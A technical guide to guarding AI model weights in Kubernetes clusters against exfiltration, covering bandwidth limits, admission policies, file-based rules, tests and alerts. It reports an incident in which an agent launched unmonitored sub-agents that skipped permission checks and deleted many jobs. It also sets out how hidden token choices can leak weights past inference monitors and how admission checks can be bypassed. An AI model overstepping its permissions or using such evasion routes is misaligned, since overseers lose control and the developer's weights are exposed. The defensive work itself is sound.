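OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that models run in sandboxes with restricted egress by default, and that OpenAI limits the rate of access to unreleased models' parameters through internal interfaces. It doesn't mention a cap on outbound bandwidth. Limiting access to the parameters doesn't limit how fast code that has already loaded them can send them out.

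### How long a theft takes

If S bytes of weights leave through N pods, each sending r bytes per second, the transfer takes:

```
T = S / (N × r)
```

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. One pod sending at 100 Gbit/s would take 80 seconds to transmit it. The table also shows the same model at two bytes and at half a byte per parameter.

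| Pods and rate | 2 bytes per parameter | 1 byte | Half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pod at 100 Gbit/s | 2.7 minutes | 80 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 1 pod at 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 1 pod at 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 1,000 pods at 10 Mbit/s each | 27 minutes | 13 minutes | 6.7 minutes |

If each pod is limited to 10 Mbit/s, a thousand compromised pods can together send a 1 TB model in about 13 minutes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. For a 1 TB model, each server's share is 100 MB, which takes 80 seconds to send at 10 Mbit/s. Limiting egress therefore requires a cap on the total as well as on each pod.

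File size on disk is a poor guide to S, because a thief can shrink the weights before sending them. A thief can compress them further than a developer would, because the stolen copy doesn't have to run efficiently in compressed form and can be repaired later with further training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that such compression could cut the time for a theft from months to days. They reduced a small model to about a sixteenth of its original size with little loss on a standard test. Their main experiments used models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to a model with a trillion, though they found signs that larger models compress better.

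It seems prudent to plan for roughly 16-fold compression. That would shrink a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter from 2 TB to 125 GB, which one pod can send at 10 Mbit/s in about 28 hours.

### Limiting each pod

A pod's specification can ask for a limit through an annotation:

```yaml
metadata:
  annotations:
    kubernetes.io/egress-bandwidth: 10M
```

The value is in bits per second, so `10M` means 10 Mbit/s. Kubernetes' *Network Plugins* marks the feature as experimental. The limit works only if the node's network software supports it, for instance because an administrator added the official bandwidth plugin to the node's network configuration. Otherwise Kubernetes stores the annotation, but the pod sends at full speed.

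The bandwidth plugin from CNI, the project behind the standard for network plugins, sets up a *token bucket filter* in the node's kernel, according to the plugin's documentation. The bucket fills with tokens at the permitted rate, r, and each packet uses up tokens in proportion to its size. When the bucket is empty, packets wait. Unused tokens accumulate up to a maximum called the burst, so a pod can send at most the burst plus r × t in t seconds. Amazon's network plugin for EKS uses the same mechanism, according to AWS's *Ensuring fair bandwidth allocation for Amazon EKS workloads*.

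Cilium reads the annotation without the bandwidth plugin. Cilium's *Bandwidth Manager* recommends against the token bucket because it scales poorly, especially on network cards with several queues. Calico also supports the annotation, with values from 1k to 1P, but its own bandwidth annotation overrides the standard one, according to Tigera's *Configure QoS Controls*. Calico applies a new limit to running pods, whereas the bandwidth plugin applies it only when someone recreates the pod.

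This admission policy requires a limit of at most 10 Mbit/s:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: limit-egress-bandwidth.example.com
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["pods", "pods/status"]
  variables:
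  - name: notes
    expression: object.metadata.?annotations.orValue({})
  - name: rate
    expression: >-
      variables.notes[?'kubernetes.io/egress-bandwidth'].orValue('')
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      isQuantity(variables.rate) &&
      quantity(variables.rate).compareTo(quantity('1k')) >= 0 &&
      quantity(variables.rate).compareTo(quantity('10M')) <= 0
    message: "egress-bandwidth must be between 1k and 10M"
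  - expression: >-
      variables.notes.all(key,
        !key.startsWith('qos.projectcalico.org/'))
    message: "Calico's own traffic annotations are not allowed"
```

The `quantity` function converts the text to a number, so the rule compares `1G` and `10M` by size rather than alphabetically. The lower bound rejects zero, which a plugin might treat as no limit. It also rejects `10m`, which is a valid Kubernetes quantity but means one hundredth of a bit per second. The second validation stops an engineer from using Calico's annotation to override the limit.

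The policy covers updates because Calico would otherwise let someone raise the limit on a running pod. Like `restrict-fabric`, it needs a binding for `weights-training` before any jobs start.

A mutating policy can add the annotation when engineers forget it. Similarly, in an open-source project described in *annotator mode*, engineers declare bandwidth among the pod's resource limits, next to processor time, and a webhook copies the value into the annotation.

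### Why one limit for all traffic doesn't suit training

The annotation limits a pod's traffic without regard to whether it leaves the cluster, and it misses several kinds of traffic entirely.

| Traffic | Does the annotation limit it? |
|---|---|
| Main interface, to the internet | Yes |
| Main interface, to a pod on another node | Yes |
| Main interface, to a pod on the same node | With the bandwidth plugin, but probably not with Cilium |
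| Extra interfaces | No |
| RDMA | No |
| Any traffic from a hostNetwork pod | No |

Cilium enforces the egress limit at the node's own network devices, which traffic between two pods on the same node doesn't normally reach. The limit also doesn't apply to hostNetwork pods or RDMA traffic, for the same reasons that network policies don't.

In a Red Hat feature request, *Support Bandwidth plugin in OCP 4.x*, a customer found that the corresponding annotation for inbound traffic had no effect on interfaces added through Multus. An administrator can instead set a limit in the definition of the extra network. StarlingX's *Bandwidth Plugin* gives an example that limits an added interface to 100 kbit/s.

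The limit can be far too low for training jobs whose workers must exchange data quickly. Suppose several workers train a model with 10 billion parameters and exchange two-byte gradients (the corrections computed at each step) over TCP. With ring all-reduce, a common method, each worker sends almost 40 GB per step, which takes about 3 seconds at 100 Gbit/s and almost nine hours at 10 Mbit/s.

A job that exchanges gradients over RDMA avoids this problem but may still save checkpoints through its main interface. At 10 Mbit/s, one pod takes 9.3 days to write a 1 TB checkpoint. Raising the limit to 10 Gbit/s cuts that to 13 minutes, but a thief could then send the weights out at the same rate.

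The annotation is more useful for pods whose main interface carries little data, such as trainers with separate paths for gradients and checkpoints, or inference pods that return text. An inference pod that generates 10,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes each, sends 0.32 Mbit/s of text. Even if the formatting around each token multiplies that several times, the total stays below 10 Mbit/s.

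### Limiting the total

Admission can cap the total indirectly by limiting the number of pods. A ResourceQuota is a built-in object that limits what a namespace may use, and the API server refuses a pod that would exceed it:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: ResourceQuota
metadata:
  name: pod-count
  namespace: weights-training
spec:
  hard:
    pods: "100"
```

With at most 100 pods at 10 Mbit/s each, the namespace can send no more than 1 Gbit/s, apart from short bursts and the kinds of traffic the annotation misses. At that rate, sending 1 TB still takes only 2.2 hours. For the transfer to take a week, the whole namespace would have to stay below about 13 Mbit/s. Divided among 1,000 trainers, that is 13 kbit/s each, which is too little even for ordinary logs.

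A much lower limit is practical at a point that carries only traffic leaving the cluster, because it doesn't slow gradients or internal logs. A proxy that is the jobs' only way out can count the bytes from all pods together. A gateway or firewall at the edge of the network can do the same, even for hostNetwork pods, RDMA traffic routed through it and nodes that an attacker controls. The limits of separate exits add up, so three gateways limited to 10 Mbit/s each allow 30 Mbit/s in total.

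Brown and colleagues note an earlier proposal to set the upload limit on inference servers just high enough to meet customer demand. Demand varies during the day, so a limit that fits the busiest hour leaves spare capacity at night. At 1 Gbit/s, 10.8 TB can leave in a day. Adding a daily cap on total bytes uploaded would stop a thief from using all of that spare capacity.

Checkpoint storage outside the cluster needs its own egress allowance, since a legitimate job may send it terabytes. A tight limit on that connection would stop training, so the connection's safety depends on the storage endpoint accepting requests only for the developer's own bucket. The rate limit should apply to whatever can copy data out of the bucket.

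### Alarms and cut-offs

A bandwidth limit only delays a theft, so someone or something has to stop the transfer before it finishes. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed probability p of detecting the thief each day. The chance that a theft lasting T days succeeds is then:

```
P(success) = (1 − p)^T
```

If the chance of detection is 10% per day, a thief who needs 9.3 days has a 38% chance of success. Cutting the transfer rate by a factor of ten extends the theft to 93 days and reduces that chance to about 1 in 17,000. The real benefit is probably smaller, because a slower transfer is less conspicuous and the daily chance of detection would probably fall.

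A developer can work backward from its response time to a limit. Let D be the time in seconds from the start of a transfer to the cut-off, and f the fraction of the weights that the developer is willing to lose. The total rate R should then satisfy:

```
R ≤ f × S / D
```

OpenAI's monitoring of its models' behavior gives an idea of D. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If D is one hour, S is the compressed 125 GB and f is 10%, R is about 28 Mbit/s. At 1 Gbit/s, the thief would have the whole compressed model in under 17 minutes.

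An automatic cut-off is faster but can stop legitimate work, such as moving a checkpoint to another data center. If large transfers need advance approval, the cut-off for everything else can be stricter. The cut-off has to end open connections, so it should block the traffic at the gateway or delete the pod instead of changing a NetworkPolicy.

Limits also help where monitoring has gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Automated monitoring covered none of these agents, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. A bandwidth limit at the edge of the network would still have applied to them.

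### Inference has to send output

A developer can cut a training cluster off from the network almost completely, but an inference service has to send answers to its users. Compromised code on an inference server can hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers by choosing among several plausible words. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that a service sending about 1 TB a day could leak a 1 TB model in roughly a day. Such a service averages 93 Mbit/s, and an egress limit below that rate would keep it from answering all its users.

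The altered answers can read naturally, so filters that look for strange text can miss them. Rinberg and colleagues instead check whether the model produced each answer. A language model picks each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a seed, so a trusted server with the same weights, prompt and seed can repeat the choice. If the inference server returned a different token, either someone changed it or small rounding differences between the machines changed which of two nearly tied tokens was picked.

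On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, this check reduced the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. The theft in the example would then take more than 200 days. The check covers only the model's answers, so an inference pod still needs a network policy that blocks its other outbound connections.

In October 2026 Anthropic said it had built a prototype that checks whether production outputs come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all of its internal token traffic, which revealed one rare and harmless fault.

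### Can a patient thief stay under the limit?

A thief who changes very few tokens may never produce a single answer suspicious enough for an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, respond by adding up weak evidence over many answers. Their monitor keeps a score that starts at 1 and, after each answer, multiplies it by:

```
E = 1 + λ × (A − q)
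```

A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch of a chosen kind and 0 otherwise, and q is a cautious estimate of how often normal answers contain one. The monitor uses only earlier answers to set λ, the weight it gives the new answer. On normal traffic E averages at most 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. The monitor averages seven such scores, which differ in how far from a near-tie a mismatch must be to count, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The probability of it ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, as long as the prompts, model and serving software stay as they were during calibration.

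In simulations on four models, the monitor caught every thief who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms. In the same test, an alarm based on Rinberg and colleagues' rule for single tokens missed all of these attacks and went off on all the normal traffic.

Thieves who know the seed are harder to catch because they can confine their changes to near-ties. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor still caught every thief who hid about 0.026 bits per token, taking a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token, because that model's normal answers contain more mismatches, which mask the thief's changes.

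At 0.030 bits per token, such a thief would have to receive about 260 trillion tokens to steal a whole 1 TB model. Accounts that together receive a billion tokens a day would need about 720 years, or 90 years for the compressed 125 GB. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that small secrets can leak much faster. A 256-bit key fits into about 8,400 tokens, and the right key might open a faster route to the weights.

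Logs and measurements from a training cluster are harder to verify, since no trusted server can replay them. If the cluster is allowed to send 100 kbit/s of them to an outside company, sending 1 TB would take two and a half years, but sending the compressed weights would take less than four months. Keeping the logs inside the cluster removes that route. If some have to leave, the developer can restrict them to a few numbers in a fixed format and track the total sent to each destination over months, because a leak this slow may never be noticeable in a single day's traffic.

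## What keeps the rules in force, and how can they be tested?

An admission rule can be correct and still not apply to a pod, perhaps because someone exempted the pod's namespace or deleted the rule. Since v1.36, Kubernetes can load rules from files on the control plane's disks, where nobody can delete them through the API. Rules loaded this way can't check whether a NetworkPolicy exists, so a cluster that holds weights also needs rules created through the API, and both kinds need regular testing.

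### Rules that let a pod through

If a webhook is down or slow to answer, the API server refuses the request by default, but Gatekeeper sets its main checks to admit it. Gatekeeper's *Customizing Admission Behavior* explains that its developers can't know how reliably the webhook will run in a given cluster. *Failing Closed* says a later audit should find whatever got in during an outage. That may be too late for weights, which an unrestricted pod could send out within minutes. An insider might also cause the outage by flooding the webhook with requests.

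Built-in policies avoid most of this risk because they run inside the API server. An administrator who needs a webhook should set its `failurePolicy` to `Fail`, run several copies, and exclude the namespace it runs in, because a webhook that is down could otherwise block its own replacement pods. For mutating webhooks, Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* instead recommends `Ignore`, with a validating rule to check the result. The mutating policy `set-egress-profile` could also use `Ignore`, since `require-egress-profile` checks its result.

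A rule in audit mode also admits pods that violate it. Administrators often introduce a rule with `validationActions: [Warn, Audit]` to see which jobs it would break, and may then forget to switch to `Deny`. A simple way to start enforcement is to add a second binding with `Deny`, which works even if the audit binding stays in place. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a request must pass under every binding that matches it.

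Exemptions can outlast their purpose. Policy Controller, a Google product based on Gatekeeper, marks an exempt namespace with a label. According to Google Cloud's *Exclude namespaces from Policy Controller*, the label stays when an administrator removes the namespace from the list of exemptions, so someone has to delete the label by hand.

Gatekeeper's *Exempting Namespaces* requires both a label on the namespace and a listing in Gatekeeper's own settings, added by someone with access to them. If the label were enough, anyone who could edit the namespace could turn off every check in it. The built-in bindings for `weights-training` don't have this problem because they select the namespace by its fixed name label.

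A flaw in Kubernetes can also give people access to an exempt namespace. CVE-2026-2270, disclosed on 24 September 2026, affected the controller for StatefulSets, a type of workload whose pods keep stable names and storage. A user who could write StatefulSets and their revision records in one namespace could make the controller create a pod in another. A pod in `kube-system` would have been exempt from `restrict-host-network`, and one in `weights-training` might have been able to mount the weights. The fix is in v1.34.12, v1.35.9, v1.36.5 and v1.37.1, according to Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending September 27, 2026* (2026). The `job-submitter` role doesn't let engineers write StatefulSets, so they couldn't have used the flaw even before the fix.

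### Pods that no rule has checked

Pods that started before a rule took effect keep running until an administrator finds and deletes them. The rules also don't apply to static pods. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a static pod with an invalid namespace name doesn't appear in the API, so only a program on the node can find it. Static pods can't mount Secrets, but they can mount the node's directories, which may contain cached weights. Administrators should turn static pods off on nodes that don't need them. On other nodes, they should restrict and log access to the directory that holds the static pod definitions and to the kubelet configuration that sets the directory's location.

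Two other routes bypass admission. Someone with access to the container runtime's socket on a node can start containers directly, so a rule should refuse pods that mount the socket or a directory above it. Someone with a client certificate for etcd can change any stored object, including the rules. Even a certificate meant only for health checks typically allows this. A firewall should allow only the API servers and backup tools to connect to etcd.

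### Rules that nobody can delete through the API

Ordinary rules are API objects, so an administrator with the right permissions can delete them. Another ordinary rule can't prevent this, because Kubernetes doesn't apply such rules to changes in admission configuration, where a faulty rule could block attempts to fix it.

Ordinary rules also take effect only after someone has created them and the API server has loaded them. A new webhook configuration takes effect within a few seconds, according to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*. The delay can be much longer when an administrator builds a cluster or restores one from a backup, and the API server may accept pods before the rules apply.

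Manifest-based admission control fixes both problems. An administrator puts policies and bindings in a directory on the API server's machine and names it in the server's admission configuration. The server doesn't become ready until it has loaded every file. Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* explains that the server evaluates these rules before those stored in the API, and that they keep working if etcd is down. They can also block changes to other admission objects. If a rule blocks something it shouldn't, an administrator can correct the file without using the API.

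Kubernetes moved the feature from alpha to beta in v1.37. That is still the newest release, and v1.38 is due on 16 December, according to Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending November 29, 2026* (2026). The design document, Kubernetes' *KEP-5793*, specifies that the feature is on by default at beta, but the reference page still describes the alpha version, which is off by default. An administrator should check whether `ManifestBasedAdmissionControlConfig` is enabled on each API server.

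Each API server reads its own copy of the files, and Kubernetes doesn't synchronize them. Suppose one of three servers lacks the label rule and a load balancer picks a server at random for each request. A pod that breaks the rule then gets through one time in three, and someone who tries ten times has a 98% chance of getting at least one pod through. Each server publishes a hash of its files as a metric, so a monitoring system can detect a difference. The hashes would match even if every server had the same wrong files, so the system should also compare them with the hash from a test server that has the approved files.

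The API server does not start if a file is invalid. If a file becomes invalid while the server is running, the server keeps the previous rules and records the failure in its log and metrics. An administrator who doesn't check them could believe a stricter rule is in force when the server is still using the old one.

These rules are secure only if the files that define them are protected. The Kubernetes project suggests that administrators could distribute the files through ConfigMaps, but a ConfigMap is an API object, so if it is in the same cluster, anyone who can edit it can change the rules. Someone who can start a pod on a control-plane node and mount the node's disk could also edit the files. The example rule against privileged pods in the Kubernetes documentation exempts the `kube-system` namespace, so it wouldn't stop such a pod in that namespace. The safest arrangement is to run the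 API servers on machines that accept no pods from the cluster. On a managed service, the provider runs the API servers, so a developer can use these rules only if the provider offers a way to supply the files.

### Combining file-based and ordinary rules

A file-based rule can't refer to objects in the API, so it can't use parameters. `require-weights-strict` therefore can't be file-based, because it looks up the NetworkPolicy as a parameter. A file-based rule that checks only the label couldn't be deleted through the API, but it would accept a correctly labeled pod even if `weights-strict` were missing. As an ordinary rule, `require-weights-strict` would refuse that pod, but a cluster administrator can delete the rule.

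A cluster can use both. The file-based layer contains every rule that needs only the submitted object, and a guard that protects the ordinary layer:

| Rule | Layer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `require-egress-profile`, `restrict-host-network`, `restrict-fabric`, `limit-egress-bandwidth` | Files | They read only the request |
| Refusal of NetworkPolicies that allow too much | Files | It reads only the submitted policy |
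| Guard against changes to the ordinary layer | Files | An ordinary rule can't do this |
| `require-weights-strict` | API | It needs a NetworkPolicy as a parameter |
| Refusal of nodes without a recent network test | API | It needs a ConfigMap as a parameter |

The guard could look like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: guard-egress-rules.static.k8s.io
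spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups:
      - admissionregistration.k8s.io
      - networking.k8s.io
      - policy.networking.k8s.io
      - apiextensions.k8s.io
      apiVersions: ["*"]
      operations: ["UPDATE", "DELETE"]
      resources:
      - validatingadmissionpolicies
      - validatingadmissionpolicybindings
      - networkpolicies
      - clusternetworkpolicies
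      - customresourcedefinitions
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      !(oldObject.metadata.name in [
        'require-weights-strict.example.com',
        'require-weights-strict-binding.example.com',
        'weights-strict',
        'weights-no-internet',
        'clusternetworkpolicies.policy.networking.k8s.io'])
    message: "the guard file on the control plane protects this object"
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
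kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: guard-egress-rules-binding.static.k8s.io
spec:
  policyName: guard-egress-rules.static.k8s.io
  validationActions: [Deny, Audit]
```

All file-based rules need names that end in `.static.k8s.io`, so the administrator has to rename the ones that move to disk. The guard rejects any change to five objects, which it identifies by name. The last object on the list is the definition of the ClusterNetworkPolicy type, and deleting it would delete every policy of that type. The example in the Kubernetes documentation instead protects objects that have a certain label, which an administrator could forget to add.

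The guard prevents anyone from removing `weights-strict` through the API, and `require-weights-strict` refuses new pods in any namespace where `weights-strict` never existed. The guard still allows people to create new objects, but a new validating rule can only refuse more requests, and the file-based check on NetworkPolicies stops policies like `debug-egress`.

An administrator who wants to change a protected object has to edit the guard on every API server, make the change and restore the guard. This is slow, but it lets the developer require a second person's approval for changes to the guard's files. The guard also prevents Kubernetes from finishing the deletion of a namespace that contains `weights-strict`.

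During a restore from backup, the file-based rules are active before the ordinary ones exist, so the API server could accept a labeled pod before anyone has restored its NetworkPolicy. A temporary file-based rule that rejects all new pods in `weights-training` would prevent this.

### How often do policies fail in practice?

In *Inside Job*, Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2025) installed 287 open-source applications from six organizations, one at a time, in an empty test cluster. They compared the network settings each application declared with the ports it actually opened, and found 634 misconfigurations in 259 of the applications. The most common, in 241 applications, was a lack of active network policies. Some of these applications came with policies that were turned off by default.

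The researchers then turned on the policies in all 101 applications that had them. In 18, other pods could still reach the application's misconfigured ports. Some strict policies had no effect because they applied to pods on the host's network.

Existing security tools missed much of this. In tests on some of the misconfigured applications, 10 of 11 tools reported use of the host's network, but only 4 reported missing network policies. Most of the tools read the configuration without checking which ports the running containers had open.

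The study measured connections to applications inside a cluster, so it doesn't show how often egress limits fail. Its sample also consists mostly of applications that organizations publish for others to use. Of the applications that organizations wrote for their own use, 39% had a misconfiguration. Still, in almost a fifth of the applications with policies, turning the policies on left some unwanted connections open, which only a test of the running application could reveal.

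### Requests that the API server must refuse

The simplest tests send the API server requests that break the rules. With Kubernetes' dry-run option, the server applies its admission rules but stores nothing, so a failed test doesn't start a dangerous pod or delete a rule. This example sends a pod with a misspelled label to each of three API servers:

```bash
for server in 10.0.0.11 10.0.0.12 10.0.0.13; do
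  kubectl --server="https://$server:6443" create \
    --dry-run=server -f misspelled-label.yaml
done
```

Contacting each server separately matters because one may have different files from the others. A passing test shows that the rule was active on that server at that moment.

| Request | The server should | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Pod with `egress-profile: weight` in `weights-training` | Refuse | The label rule is active |
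| Pod that follows every rule | Accept | The refusals don't come from a fault that blocks everything |
| hostNetwork pod in an ordinary namespace | Refuse | The ban extends beyond the training namespaces |
| hostNetwork pod in `weights-rdma` with the wrong service account | Refuse | The exception is as narrow as intended |
| Change of a test pod's label to `debug`, including through `pods/status` | Refuse | A running pod keeps its label |
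| New NetworkPolicy `debug-egress` | Refuse | This policy can't loosen the limits |
| Deletion of the binding for `require-weights-strict` | Refuse | The guard protects the binding |
| Labeled pod in a staging cluster without `weights-strict` | Refuse | The parameter lookup works |

The test program should check that the error message names the expected rule, not just that the request was refused. An engineer with the `job-submitter` role can't create pods directly, so if the test ran under that role, the API server would refuse the pod with the misspelled label at authorization, even if the label rule were missing. The test account therefore needs permission to create pods and delete rules. Because those permissions would be valuable to a thief, the developer should keep the account's credentials outside the cluster and, except for the requests that set up the test pod, investigate any request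 from it that isn't a dry run.

A dry run of a Job tests only the rules for Jobs, because the controller never creates the pods. Occasionally running a real Job, with dummy data in place of weights, tests the whole sequence.

These tests should run daily, after every rule change, and in a staging cluster before every Kubernetes upgrade. New releases can add ways to request the same thing. In v1.37, for example, a feature became stable that lets a pod get a device through Dynamic Resource Allocation by naming an ordinary resource, without a device claim. A rule that checked only claims would miss such a pod. `restrict-fabric` also lists the permitted resources, so it would catch the pod.

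### Connections that must fail

Refusal tests don't involve network traffic. For that, a developer can run *probe pods*, which have a trainer's labels, service account and network interfaces but no weights, and have them try forbidden connections:

| Attempt from the probe pod | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|
| TCP connection to an outside server, over IPv4 and IPv6 | The pod can't reach that server over TCP through its main interface |
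| UDP and ICMP packets to the same server | The limits cover these protocols too |
| Connection to 10.20.0.16, next to the permitted storage address | The exception covers no more than it should |
| Lookup of an outside name, through the resolver and any cache on the node | Neither forwards that query |
| Connection to a notebook in another namespace | The pod can't use that notebook as a relay |
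| Upload to a second storage account that the developer owns | The storage endpoint doesn't accept every account |
| Connection to the outside server through each extra interface | Those interfaces offer no route to it |
| RDMA connection to a machine outside the trainers' partition | The fabric keeps the two apart |

The outside server should belong to the developer and record everything it receives, because a program that sends UDP packets gets no confirmation that they arrived. A machine outside the cluster should also contact the server during the test to confirm that it is up, since every probe would pass if it were down.

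The probe should try to connect as soon as it starts, because a plugin may take time to enforce a new policy. It should then keep trying for a few minutes.

Testing a few nodes isn't enough. If one node in 100 has a faulty plugin, a test of ten randomly chosen nodes has only a 10% chance of including it. A DaemonSet, which runs one pod on each node, can test them all, but it usually can't test network cards that a training job is using.

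A probe can instead run as an init container inside the training pod, where it shares the pod's network, including the extra interfaces. If a forbidden connection succeeds, the probe exits with an error and the main program doesn't start. A mutating policy can add the probe to every pod, and a validating rule can require that the probe use its approved image. This tests the actual pod that will hold the weights, but only for the destinations the probe tries and only at the start of the job.

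### Checking pods that are already running

A separate program has to check the pods that are already running. This command lists every pod in the namespace that has the wrong label or none:

```bash
kubectl get pods -n weights-training -l 'egress-profile!=weights'
```

An empty result shows that every pod the API server has a record of in the namespace has the label, including pods created before the rule. The program should also list all pods on the host's network and compare them with an approved list.

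It should then compare the stored NetworkPolicies and ClusterNetworkPolicies with the approved files, which would reveal any extra or changed policies. It also needs to check which pods have the labels that the policies use for permitted destinations, such as `app: log-collector`. Developers rated label collisions, in which unrelated components share a label, as the most serious type of problem that Bufalino and colleagues reported to them.

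A program on each node can find pods that the API server doesn't know about by listing the running containers and comparing them with the API's records. A match shows that nobody has started a hidden static pod or used the runtime's socket to start a container, unless an attacker who controls the node has falsified the list.

### Alerts when a rule changes

The API server can record every request in an audit log. The developer should get an alert whenever someone creates, changes or deletes an admission policy, binding, webhook configuration or network policy. Changes to namespace labels and to roles that grant write access to these objects should also trigger an alert. The developer should review refused attempts too. A binding with the `Audit` action adds each failed validation to the log, and a name ending in `.static.k8s.io` shows that the failure came from a file-based rule.

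The audit log doesn't record changes to the rule files or direct changes to etcd. The developer can monitor the rule file directories on each API server and set alerts for an unexpected hash or a failed reload. If the cluster uses webhooks, an increase in `apiserver_admission_webhook_fail_open_count` means the API server has admitted requests because a webhook failed.

If the alert system breaks, no alerts arrive, just as in a week without changes. An administrator can test the system by regularly changing a harmless rule and checking that the alert arrives. If it does, the whole chain, from the audit log to the person on duty, worked for that kind of change.
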